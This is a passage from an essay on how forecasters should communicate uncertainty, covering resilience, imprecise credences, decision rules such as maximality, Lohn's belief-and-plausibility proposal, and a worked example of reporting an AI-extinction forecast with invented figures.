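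Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends reporting resilience alongside the number. Someone who has thought only briefly about famine in South Sudan might put the chance of one this year at 12% and add that five more hours' work would probably move the estimate by 6 points. They could also compare their estimate with a better forecaster's, saying they are 95% sure that the superforecasters' median would be between 0% and 45%.

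Many people would instead say "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely" to avoid sounding too sure. Lewis objects that this discards information without telling the listener how unsure the speaker is. If somebody multiplies the rounded figure by others, the result inherits the error. Rounding a calibrated 12% to 10% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, so detecting the harm would take a great many forecasts. But rounding can still reverse a decision. For a customer who could pay £11 to prevent a £100 loss, paying is worthwhile at 12% but not at 10%.

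If a decision depends on the difference between 10% and 12%, a hasty guess seems a poor basis for it. Lewis replies that this is a reason to improve the guess. If that is impossible, or the decision can't wait, the unrounded number is still the best one to use.

The rule for predictable updating applies here too, so a forecaster who says 12% can think she is equally likely to end up at 6% or 18%, but she can't expect to end up at 18% on average. Lewis points out that giving these numbers lets her check later how well she predicted her own changes of mind, which she can't do with a vague phrase. He thinks this much detail would be a waste of words in a quick estimate of when someone will be back from the shops.

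### Refusing to settle on one number

Some philosophers think a forecaster with poor evidence should have an *imprecise credence*, which is a set of probabilities, instead of a single credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The members would all say about 50% for the coin with 100 recorded tosses, but their answers might range from 0% to 100% for the unfamiliar coin.

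Resilience also distinguishes the coins, but it can't justify preferring to bet on the familiar one, since both bets have the same expected value. Many people do have such preferences, as a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of blue is below a third, and the second only if it is above a third, so no single probability fits both.

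In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, which he takes as a sign that they already accept some imprecision. A reader replied that 0.5 is just as precise, and that the extra digits sound silly because they suggest far too much resilience. The reply seems right, since someone who believes in precise credences can also find those digits absurd.

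Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written about whether anyone can predict the total long-run effects of their actions, has a stronger argument. Suppose you have thought hard about whether pausing AI development would reduce existential risk. There are serious reasons on both sides, and you can't say that either side's are stronger or that they are equally strong. Then an open letter calling for a pause, which you take as some evidence for pausing, grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If your credence had been exactly 50%, the new signatures should make you favour the pause. DiGiovanni thinks they shouldn't in this case, because you hadn't judged the two sides equally strong.

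One critic answered that the signatures should affect the credence, and that they seem irrelevant only because a few more minutes' thought could move it much further. This describes a precise credence with low resilience. But DiGiovanni argues that, however long you have thought, choosing a number is arbitrary if evidence and sound principles don't determine one.

Suppose the customer has an imprecise credence that the pump will fail, ranging from 20% to 40%. Going without the £30 valve then has an expected cost of between £20 and £40. Under the *maximality* rule, you should prefer one option to another only if it has the better expected outcome at every probability in the range. Buying the valve is better at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so the customer may do either. DiGiovanni thinks the ranges for the long-run effects of our actions are so wide that no action is ever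 preferable to another on the basis of its total consequences. People could still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

### Can imprecise credences guide decisions?

Elga argues that this indecision can be costly. Suppose someone offers you two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first wins £15 on tails and loses £10 on heads, and the second does the reverse. If your credence in heads covers the whole range from 0% to 100%, you may refuse each bet. But taking both guarantees a profit of £5.

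Others replied that some rules for making decisions with imprecise credences do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that imprecise credences could be the right account of belief even if there were no good decision rule for them. That may be true, but the customer would still have to decide whether to buy the valve.

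Imprecise credences can also make information look harmful. In an example from Roger White, someone paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes a claim you know nothing about on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in the claim, which runs from 0% to 100%. The same happens if the negation faces up.

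So looking at the coin has made you less decided, whatever you saw. A bet that wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails was clearly good before you looked, and now you may refuse it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, free information has positive expected value for people with precise credences. This example undermines the same claim for people with imprecise credences, though Bradley and Steele think they can partly rescue it.

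In August 2026, a forum competition invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, gave first prize to Elliott Thornley, who used randomised choices to show that even imprecise credences can rule out some actions. Suppose the customer has no idea how likely the pump is to fail, and can also buy a £20 kit that halves any flood damage. The kit beats the valve at a 10% chance of failure and beats doing nothing at 50%, so no other single option is better at every probability. But tossing a coin to decide between the valve and nothing has an expected cost of 15 + 50p pounds, which is £5 less than the kit's 20 + 50p at every probability p.

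Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the maximality rule is too abrupt. Going without the valve is permissible if the customer's range is 29% to 90%, but not if it is 31% to 90%. He suggested measuring preferences by degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. With that formula, the same change in the customer's range raises the preference for the valve only from 0.97 to 1.03.

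DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges, and according to Aldred and Tremlett the essays didn't significantly change the judges' minds. One judge noted that an action can pass Thornley's test because one probability in the set favours it, even if it looks terrible under another. Another doubted that anyone could locate the ends of a range well enough to use Vinding's formula. That doubt also counts against imprecise credences, because a forecaster who finds it arbitrary to choose a single number would have to choose both ends of a range instead.

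### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also uses two numbers but defines them by the evidence. Lohn argues that a single probability of AI catastrophe mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is by far the larger part. He would add *belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and *plausibility*, one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

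Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six definitely has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, he thinks 1/3 would be reasonable, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

For AI, he would ask experts to divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates probability as C/(C + N). He applies this to an earlier study in which a group concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%.

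| Possible meaning | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Concerned, nearly total ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Sceptical, half ignorance | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

A government would learn very different things from the first two rows, although the probability is the same in both. Lohn also shows that the concerned group and the sceptics could agree completely on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

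These are useful questions, but Lohn doesn't give enough support for the probability in the second row. His formula assumes that the unknown part divides in the same proportions as the known part. In the die example, this means that a third of the unseen sides have stars. Someone who thinks each unseen side is equally likely to have a star or be blank should say 5/12, or about 42%. In the second row, almost the whole forecast depends on a similar assumption. With a fallback probability of 2% for the unknown part, the forecast is 2.1%, and with a fallback of 50%, it is 49.9%. Belief and plausibility show how much is unknown, but a decision-maker also needs the fallback probability.

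Combining experts' judgements is harder still. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to safety, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2%. Yager's rule instead gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, because it counts conflict between experts as ignorance. Lohn accepts that getting such different results from different methods is an important shortcoming. He also expects experts' answers about belief and plausibility to deserve as much scepticism as their probabilities, and says his main aim is clearer communication.

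### What a clear report contains

A forecaster can give most of this information without a new kind of probability. She can state the probability her own argument or model implies, how likely she thinks it is to be sound, and the probability she would give if it isn't. Her final number follows from these three, and she can also say what would change it. This also meets Ngo's request that people explain their models instead of giving only numbers.

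Suppose she is asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. With invented figures, her report might look like this.

| Part of the report | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Estimate from her own model | 15% |
| Chance that the model is sound | 40% |
| Fallback if it isn't | 2% |
| Estimate after allowing for error | 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 2% = 7.2% |
| What would change it | A two-year study of whether safety methods keep working as AI becomes more capable |
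| How far it would move | A one in three chance of rising to 11.1%, otherwise a fall to 5.25% |

The last row is coherent because its two possible results average 7.2%. One comes from raising the chance that her model is sound to 70%, and the other from lowering it to 25%.

Readers can now substitute their own figures. Someone who would set the fallback at 20% but accepts everything else gets 18%. Someone who accepts the fallback but thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound gets 12.4%. If they had all published only their final numbers, nobody could tell what they disagreed about.

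If she can't settle on exact figures, she can give ranges and check whether the decision changes within them. Suppose the chance that the model is sound is between 20% and 60%, and the fallback probability is between 0.5% and 10%. Her forecast then lies between 3.4% and 13%. A policy that would remove the whole risk at a cost of 2% of what is at stake would be worthwhile anywhere in that range. At a cost of 10%, it would be worthwhile near the top of the range but not at her best estimate of 7.2%.

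Her report also helps to show whether to wait for the study. Suppose the policy costs 6% of what is at stake. Adopting it now is better than doing nothing, since 6% is below 7.2%. Waiting for the study and adopting the policy only after bad news would have an expected cost of

⅓ × 6% + ⅔ × 5.25% = 5.5%,

so the study is worth 0.5% of what is at stake if there is no danger in the meantime. But nobody would have the policy's protection during those two years. If the chance of extinction in that time, in the case where the study brings bad news, is above 1.5%, it is better to adopt the policy now.
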